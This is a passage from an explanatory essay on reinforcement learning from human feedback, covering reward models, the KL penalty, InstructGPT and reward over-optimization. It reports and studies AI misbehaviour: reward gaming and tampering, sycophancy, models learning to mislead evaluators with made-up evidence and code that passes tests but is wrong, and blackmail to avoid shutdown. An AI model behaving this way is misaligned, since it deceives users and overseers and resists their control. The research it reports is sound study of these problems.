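| Natural language | People set tasks and give feedback in words | Amount, distribution | Yes |
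| Model-based planning | The agent predicts and scores outcomes before acting | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes | Little, and mainly for other purposes |
| Side-constraints | A separate model blocks certain actions | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes | Mostly as filters on a finished model |
| Adversarial training | A search finds behaviour that fools the reward model, which then trains on it | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap | In experiments, with good results |
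| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model shows how unsure it is | Amount, distribution, reward-result gap | In experiments, mostly to choose comparisons |
| Inductive bias | Designers shape how the reward model generalises | Amount, distribution, reward-result gap | Not as planned; researchers mostly remove unwanted biases |

**Online feedback.** Leike gave an example of the problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. In the Atari game Hero, which awards points for shooting spiders, an agent learned to stand next to a spider, start firing and turn away. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it were about to hit, so the agent kept doing this. A person who sees this can mark it as bad, and the updated reward model will stop rewarding it.

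Developers of language models now work this way, though seldom continuously. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies usually keep updating their comparisons and reward models rather than running RLHF as a single pass. Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, chosen in a better way, they matched a method that collected 200,000 before training the policy.

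However, their judge was simulated by a larger reward model that chose between answers with exactly the probabilities the Bradley–Terry formula gives. Real people's errors don't follow the formula so closely, so the saving may be smaller with them. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues projected for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updated the reward model during training, but it used the policy's answers and the reward model's own scores for them. No person gave new judgements, so a trick like the one in Hero could go unnoticed.

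**Uncertainty estimates.** To choose comparisons, Asghari and colleagues added a hundred small networks to the reward model. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the judge saw the two answers on which the small networks' predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the system picked "positive" and "Neutral" as an informative pair. It ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative, since a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. Choosing by disagreement had been unreliable with three networks in 2017, so the method may have needed better uncertainty estimates.

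Leike and colleagues also wanted agents to act cautiously or ask a person when the reward model was unsure. This has proved harder. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement about an answer and the answer's quality. It was strong for answers designed to fool a reward model (−0.70) but almost absent for ordinary answers (−0.05). A penalty for uncertainty would therefore add noise to most of training and help mainly in extreme cases. They also noted that earlier work with several reward models had slowed reward hacking without preventing it.

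**Adversarial training.** Bukharin and colleagues had better results when they used disagreement to find bad answers. They trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The policy fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time, sometimes with answers that had no punctuation or random text in the middle. They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better.

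After two rounds the attack stopped working, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking. Leike and colleagues had worried that adversarial training would need too much human labelling, but this method needed no extra labels. But it can't find a mistake that both reward models make.

**Existing data.** In 2018 this remedy included paying people to annotate films, which Leike and colleagues estimated would cost around $50 million for about 500,000 hours. Language-model developers instead relied mostly on pretraining, which needs no annotation. Leike and colleagues had also suggested that agents with broad knowledge might be easier to align, because they would already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation and would need less feedback to learn what a user wants.

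**Natural language.** Leike and colleagues proposed that a reward model take written instructions into account, so that one model could serve many tasks. This is now ordinary practice. For example, Asghari and colleagues' reward model scores each answer in light of the user's prompt. Leike and colleagues also hoped that people could give feedback in words, an idea that later returned as written principles and rubrics.

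**Hierarchical feedback.** If an agent were writing a novel, people would judge spelling and tone passage by passage, and plot and character over the whole book. The closest equivalent in language models is to reward each step of a chain of reasoning as well as the final answer. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), rewarding steps has worked better than rewarding only answers, particularly in mathematics, but is more complex to implement.

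Other researchers have had less success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many ways of rewarding steps, on three sizes of model and two datasets, and none helped. A plausible signal for one kind of problem did not carry over to others. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding steps improved a small model's accuracy but could make its reasoning unstable, while combining step rewards with rewards for the final answer worked well. That study used single training runs and a sample of 45 problems, so its results are only suggestive. Steps are also easier to check in mathematics than in a novel, which was the case the proposal was meant to address.

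**Off-policy feedback.** Ordinary feedback can correct only what an agent has already done. Leike and colleagues wanted people to be able to mark an outcome as bad before it happened, perhaps by describing it in words. Synthetic training data comes closest to this. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment, where a model given a task acts against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. His colleagues made example answers for supervised training, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward modeling. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 on, the behaviour fell to essentially zero in their tests. They used all three measures together, so it is unclear how much the reward-modeling data contributed. Earlier models had already behaved this way in tests, so Anthropic was correcting a failure it had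 already seen.

**Model-based planning.** An agent that can predict the results of its actions can use the reward model to reject a harmful plan before acting on it. If it judges all predicted outcomes by its current reward model, it also has no reason to tamper with its reward, because rewriting that model would not raise a plan's score.

Language agents that plan in this way exist, but according to *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), most of them join separate prompts with fixed rules and do not learn planning as a skill. Agents that have a simulator available fail to use it for foresight, judging by the title of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). *Seer* (2026) gave research agents a simulator that predicts what a tool will return, so that they could compare options before using the tool. The part that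 compares the options learned from the outcomes of earlier runs, not from people's approval. The purpose was to make the agents better at research, whereas the 2018 plan included foresight mainly for safety.

**Side-constraints.** Leike and colleagues pointed out that a large penalty may not stop an agent from doing something forbidden. If the act loses 10 points but leads to a gain of 15 later, the agent still gains 5 overall. A side-constraint blocks the action instead, but someone has to know which actions to block. Bukharin and colleagues mention the nearest equivalent for language models, which is a reward model that moderates the system while people use it. Such a filter can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the policy that wrote the answer.

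**Inductive bias.** A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. Leike and colleagues thought reward models might need unusual designs. Common networks, for example, extrapolate in straight lines far beyond their training data, so the predicted reward for an extreme input could grow without limit.

Recent work has mostly tried to remove unwanted biases. Fein and colleagues corrected some of the simpler ones by adjusting reward models after training, using few labels. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers at Alibaba and two institutions in Shenzhen reduced biases related to length, flattery and format. They traced the length bias to the comparisons, since people tend to prefer detailed answers, which are longer.

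Other biases come from the pretrained model that the reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two open model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It found systematic differences in values between the two groups and traced them to the pretrained models. Two developers who collect the same comparisons but start from different pretrained models may therefore end up with reward models that favour different values.

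## From robot clips to text: reinforcement learning from human feedback

The agents of 2017 started from an untrained policy, so people spent many of their first comparisons judging aimless movement. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018), a team that included three of the same researchers had agents imitate an expert's play first, then improve on it with a reward model fitted to both comparisons and demonstrations. The agents learned Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, which all demand a lot of exploration. Language models had an even better start, because they had already learned to write in pretraining.

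### The first language experiments, 2019

The team Geoffrey Irving had started at OpenAI published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The paper used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Two of its four tasks were about style. The model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). People saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one in one task, and the most vividly descriptive one in the other.

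People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original on 88% of excerpts for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same results. The team also trained a model using, instead of human choices, a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness, people preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

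In an earlier version, the team asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, many scores could cluster at values such as 7 and 8, and scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy. Christiano had expected such problems with absolute scores when he first wrote about the idea.

### The penalty for drift

A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices is reliable only for text similar to what people judged. If the policy does nothing but maximise its score, the text becomes incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model:

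R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy in training gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model gave it with probability ρ(y|x). If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.30 and the penalty for that answer is 2.30β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name. β sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

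The policy that maximises this reward on average has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. The starting model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2. If p is the policy's new probability of giving B, the quantity to maximise is

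2p − β [ p log(p / 0.1) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.9) ]

The slope of this expression is zero when the odds of B, p/(1 − p), equal the starting odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by exp(2/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 7.39, so B's weight is 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739. A's weight is still 0.9, so B's probability is 0.739 / 1.639, or 0.45. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 54.6, so B's weight is 5.46 and its probability is 5.46 / 6.36, or 0.86.

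At β = 1, the best policy gives the worse answer more than half the time. Always giving B would earn a reward of 2 with a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, a net loss of 0.30. Not training would leave a net reward of 0.20. At p = 0.45, the average reward is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.41, for a net reward of 0.49.

The formula also shows that this kind of training reweights answers the starting model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. At β = 1, an answer that the starting model would give one time in a million needs a score about 13.8 points higher than that of a near-certain rival to become equally likely. This is one reason to ask how much of RLHF's success is due to pretraining.

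Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. Ziegler and colleagues calculated it for a small model with a known reward, and their policies were still well short of it after two million practice continuations, though more training closed most of the gap. Both the penalty and the length of training therefore limit drift.

A programming error once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with the penalty flipped too, training kept the text close to natural language while it optimized for the lowest ratings. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

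### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For each task, people made 60,000 choices among four summaries. The trained model beat a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. It also beat the human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news.

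However, it lost to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. People preferred the copied sentences on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The trained model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It chose which sentences to copy and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello", but the original GPT-2 skipped them too. Copying also kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the trained model was accurate on 26 from Reddit and 29 from news, while the supervised model, which paraphrased more, was accurate on only 8 and 19.

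Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was the easiest way to please them. That did not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by a person, and the researchers suspected that some were checking mainly for copying because that was quick to do. Researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options about 60% of the time, but with the hired labelers less than half the time. The reward model had learned the labelers' judgments, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

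Part of the trouble came from how they collected the labels. As in 2017, people judged new output while the policy trained, and the team refitted the reward model 19 times. The labeling company had to return answers quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers were already in the training data. A bug in any part of the system broke the whole run. Judging new output did help, since people preferred the resulting summaries about two times in three to those from a policy trained using only labels of the original model's output. Ziegler and colleagues decided that in future they would gather a batch of comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy against it, and then gather another batch from the new policy.

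### Better labels, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit task but changed how they worked with labelers. They first compared summaries themselves, then wrote detailed instructions, paid new labelers to complete training, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers had to write down what they understood from each of two summaries before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. They then compared the two summaries. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

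The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons, and the policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Both started from models fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues then measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the user's own. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger feedback model's summaries even more often.

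Length explains part of this result, because the feedback models learned to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries cover more. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. After the adjustment, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time.

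The new labels also help explain why copying did so well in 2019. On Reddit posts, simple copying now did poorly, which suggests that the earlier labelers had overrated it. On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked. Those summaries had started as bullet points, so they were easy to beat.

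The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, trained only on Reddit, also summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long.

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The team couldn't also afford to pay people to write an equivalent number of careful summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The supervised models they compared against imitated Reddit users instead, so the results don't settle whether the same effort spent on good demonstrations would have done as well. Stiennon and colleagues thought reward modeling was more likely to scale to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time, the same argument made in 2018.

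### InstructGPT's three stages, 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the single task with whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Most of the prompts came from people trying out models on the company's website. Almost half were requests for a piece of writing, and others were for answers to questions, ideas, conversation or a rewrite. About 40 contractors wrote and judged the answers. The researchers started with versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and called the trained models InstructGPT.

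Training had three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties, which the team dropped. A network with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the winner of each pair.
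3. **Policy training.** The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to raise the score, less the KL penalty.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It is trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss used in 2017, but on comparisons of whole answers instead of clips. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that made the contractors' example answers score zero on average.

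For the third stage they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. They set β to 0.02 and measured drift from the fine-tuned model. The penalty looks weak, since that value would make B all but certain in the two-answer example, but the right value of β depends on the scale of the scores and the length of the answers.

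The team trained even the 175-billion-parameter policy against the 6-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models could predict people's choices a little better, but they trained less stably and would have made policy training take much more compute. The team could keep repeating the second and third stages, but most of the ranked answers came from supervised models and only some from policies that had been through the third stage.

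Policy training made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β didn't solve this, even at a hundred times the normal value, and it cut the reward sharply. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third stage recovered most of the lost performance without making people like the answers any less.

### What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning

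Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, which was the result that drew the most attention.

These numbers combine the effects of two kinds of training, because InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before any reward model scored it. From worst to best, the ranking was GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, the supervised fine-tuned model, and the RLHF model. To isolate the effect of RLHF, we can compare InstructGPT with the supervised model of the same size. People preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. That is a large gain, but InstructGPT also used more human work, since it had rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the 13,000 demonstrations.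 As in 2020, nobody tested what the same contractors could have achieved by writing more answers.

Two versions of GPT-3 were each fine-tuned on about a million examples from existing academic tasks. Raters preferred their outputs to the supervised model's only 27% and 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought such datasets favoured tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

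Other measures improved less evenly. In tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and far more when told to be toxic. Bias didn't improve. During training the contractors put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

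Two of InstructGPT's faults seem to come from the human data. Given the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise. Given the question of what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it generated the answer that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused the second fault by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

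The training also seemed to generalise. More than 96% of the data was in English and very little of it was code, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French and explain a short program. These are selected examples, not measurements, and the model often answered in English when the prompt was in another language.

The 2018 plan assumed one user whose intentions the agent should learn. InstructGPT had many customers, and contractors judged its answers instead of them. The contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, guessed what each customer had meant and followed rules written by OpenAI. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned more than particular people's tastes, the team trained it on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested it on the rest. It predicted the choices of the held-out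 contractors 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those it had trained on. This supports the claim that the contractors shared a standard, but it doesn't show that customers shared it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a particular group for a particular use, and did not claim that this was the right group.

### What changed between 2017 and 2022

| | Agents in 2017 | InstructGPT in 2022 |
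|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Pairs of clips, one or two seconds long | Rankings of four to nine written answers |
| Fitting the reward model | Bradley–Terry, allowing for 10% random answers | Bradley–Terry without that allowance |
| What gets a score | Every step, added up over the clip | The whole answer, once |
| Reward model | Usually three networks, averaged | One network |
| Starting policy | Untrained | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on demonstrations |
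| When people give labels | Throughout training | In batches, mostly on the supervised model's answers |
| Penalty for drift | None | KL penalty |
| Length of a task | Many steps, each affecting the next observation | One prompt and one answer |

The core of the 2017 method stayed the same for text. People still compare outputs, a separate network learns to predict their choices using the same formula, and a policy gradient algorithm trains the policy on those predictions.

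Giving one score to a whole answer leaves more of the credit assignment to the policy's training. The score comes only at the end, so training needs many answers to determine which words raised or lowered it. This is manageable for short tasks. Dropping the sequential setting also had other consequences, which became important when models began to use tools.

Christiano and colleagues had wanted to do without demonstrations, but the pipeline for text starts with them. Writing an answer is much easier than demonstrating how a four-legged robot should move, and the demonstrations only have to give the policy a reasonable start, since training on comparisons can improve it further.

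Language models could be trained on comparisons collected in batches, although the agents of 2017 went wrong when people stopped judging them. The pretrained start and the KL penalty probably explain the difference. Both keep the policy's answers close to ones that people have already judged, so the reward model has less chance to go wrong unnoticed. The penalty doesn't remove the risk, and Stiennon and colleagues saw summaries get worse when they trained too hard against the reward model.

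### Adoption

The 2018 plan required that aligned agents cost little more to train than others, and InstructGPT easily met that condition. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the RLHF run took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for any ability a model loses by being aligned, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. They reduced these losses on standard tests, which made RLHF easier for companies to accept.

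OpenAI had a further commercial reason to use the method. The customers whose prompts trained InstructGPT were already trying earlier versions, which had learned only from demonstrations, and OpenAI had notified them that it could train on what they typed. Each release therefore brought in prompts for the next, and the researchers could see how the method worked for paying customers, which they could not learn from tests on Atari games. They counted this among the project's main lessons, because alignment research had until then been mostly theory or small experiments.

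The method then spread beyond OpenAI to models such as Anthropic's Claude. Researchers at Anthropic in 2025 and at Google DeepMind in 2026 were still working with reward models, but this is weaker evidence about the use of human comparisons. The reward-modeling data Leike described at Anthropic was synthetic, and the judge in the DeepMind experiments was another reward model. Outsiders can tell how much of InstructGPT's reward came from people because Ouyang and colleagues published the number of rankings, the instructions to labelers and the training settings. They can't tell this about a later chatbot just from knowing that it used a reward model.

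## What happens when training exploits the learned reward

A reward model is an estimate of what people would approve of, and it is wrong in places. Training a policy against it raises the score, whether through better answers or by exploiting the model's mistakes. Answers usually improve early in training. Over-optimization begins when more training keeps raising the score but lowers true quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

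### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The boat circling in the lagoon is gaming. An agent that tampers might influence the people giving feedback, alter what the reward model observes, or change the code or the memory that holds the score. Super Mario World, for instance, lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could give itself a higher score.

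A more accurate reward model reduces gaming, while preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware. Leike and colleagues thought the known examples of tampering were somewhat contrived and that careful software design might prevent tampering. A chatbot that only writes answers has little access to the program that scores them, so gaming is the main concern until models begin to use tools.

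### The frozen reward model in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, judges normally kept comparing clips while the agent trained. For one test, the researchers took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's task seems easier, because the reward model was already trained and no longer changed.

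The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained the usual way in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. The published curves show only one run for each of these games, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder failure in Pong when all the comparisons came at the start.

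The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when judges had stopped correcting the reward model. Even with continued feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

### Measuring over-optimization in language models

Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse when they trained too hard, but tracking the effect closely would have taken a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing.

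They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's choices. They trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the policy's answers really were.

The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d(a − b ln d)

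Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The starting policy scores 0 on average, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
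| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |

Past d = 7.4, the answers are worse than before training. The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. A KL divergence of 7.4 means that a typical answer from the trained policy is about 1,600 times as likely as it was before training. The formula can't be exact very close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

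Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This produced a slightly different curve, d(a − bd). They chose that formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it also fit when they tested it for n up to 60,000.

### Why the score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer's proxy score is 2 points above the mean, its true quality is on average 1 point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

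Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even when the extra length doesn't help. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

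In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b but about the same a. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it out to d = 4.5. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than guessing. In a test of only two policy sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started out better, but it over-optimized by about the same amount.

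The KL penalty, which had kept earlier policies from drifting into nonsense, did not raise the gold score reached at any given distance from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

A policy can also over-optimize without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and measures quality by GPT-4's judgments. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

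### How much training a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

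√min(log M, K)

Each part of the formula sets a separate limit. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its reward model is, and one that may move further is still limited by how much information the comparisons contain about which answers are better. Aouad and colleagues concluded that K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the comparisons' value, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

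They tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score grew with √log M as predicted, even when random errors changed about a third of the labels. This growth was slow, since √log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over a 500-fold increase in comparisons.

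The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best scores, compared with 99.0% for log M. The labels came from a model, and the researchers chose or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing with human labels and policy training.

Other recent work tries to make the reward model harder to exploit. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training is the most encouraging result so far, but in 2026 Fein and colleagues still measured exploitable biases in good reward models.

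### When people approve of the wrong thing

In all these measurements, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Real labels can differ from what people want, and a reward model that predicts them perfectly will reproduce the difference.

Length is the simplest example, and it had already explained part of the success of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied the link between length and reward in RLHF. One of its reward models learned from votes on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and the policy trained on it wrote longer answers of lower quality. People may favor length too much, and the reward model may then extend their preference to lengths that nobody judged.

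Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, is harder to trace. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

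Two papers from 2026 weaken the case against human comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was correct. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

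*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training, using three tests. Much of the sycophancy was already there after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferences often changed it little or not at all. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were used for supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that developers can't fix sycophancy just by cleaning up the comparisons. It doesn't show that approval is a safe target, since a different reward signal or a longer training run could still amplify sycophancy.

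### Did RLHF teach models to mislead their judges?

More seriously, training on approval may make mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

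The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

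Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved of more answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
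| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent about as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original model's. When answering questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but was still wrong. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less.

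Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputed the result after examining the code. They argued that major bugs made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. According to their full write-up, the policy couldn't learn to be right, so it was natural for it to learn to be persuasive. In the programming task, the code cut off about 35% of the prompts.

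They reran question answering with the general reward model, starting from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 and making some small changes. The reward hacking disappeared, but the model still learned little. After they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly. They did not rerun the other two settings, and they stressed that they were not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

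The original numbers are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critique still suggests a narrower lesson, that a policy with no way to earn reward by being right may earn it by being persuasive. That situation could also arise without a bug, on tasks that are too hard for the policy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

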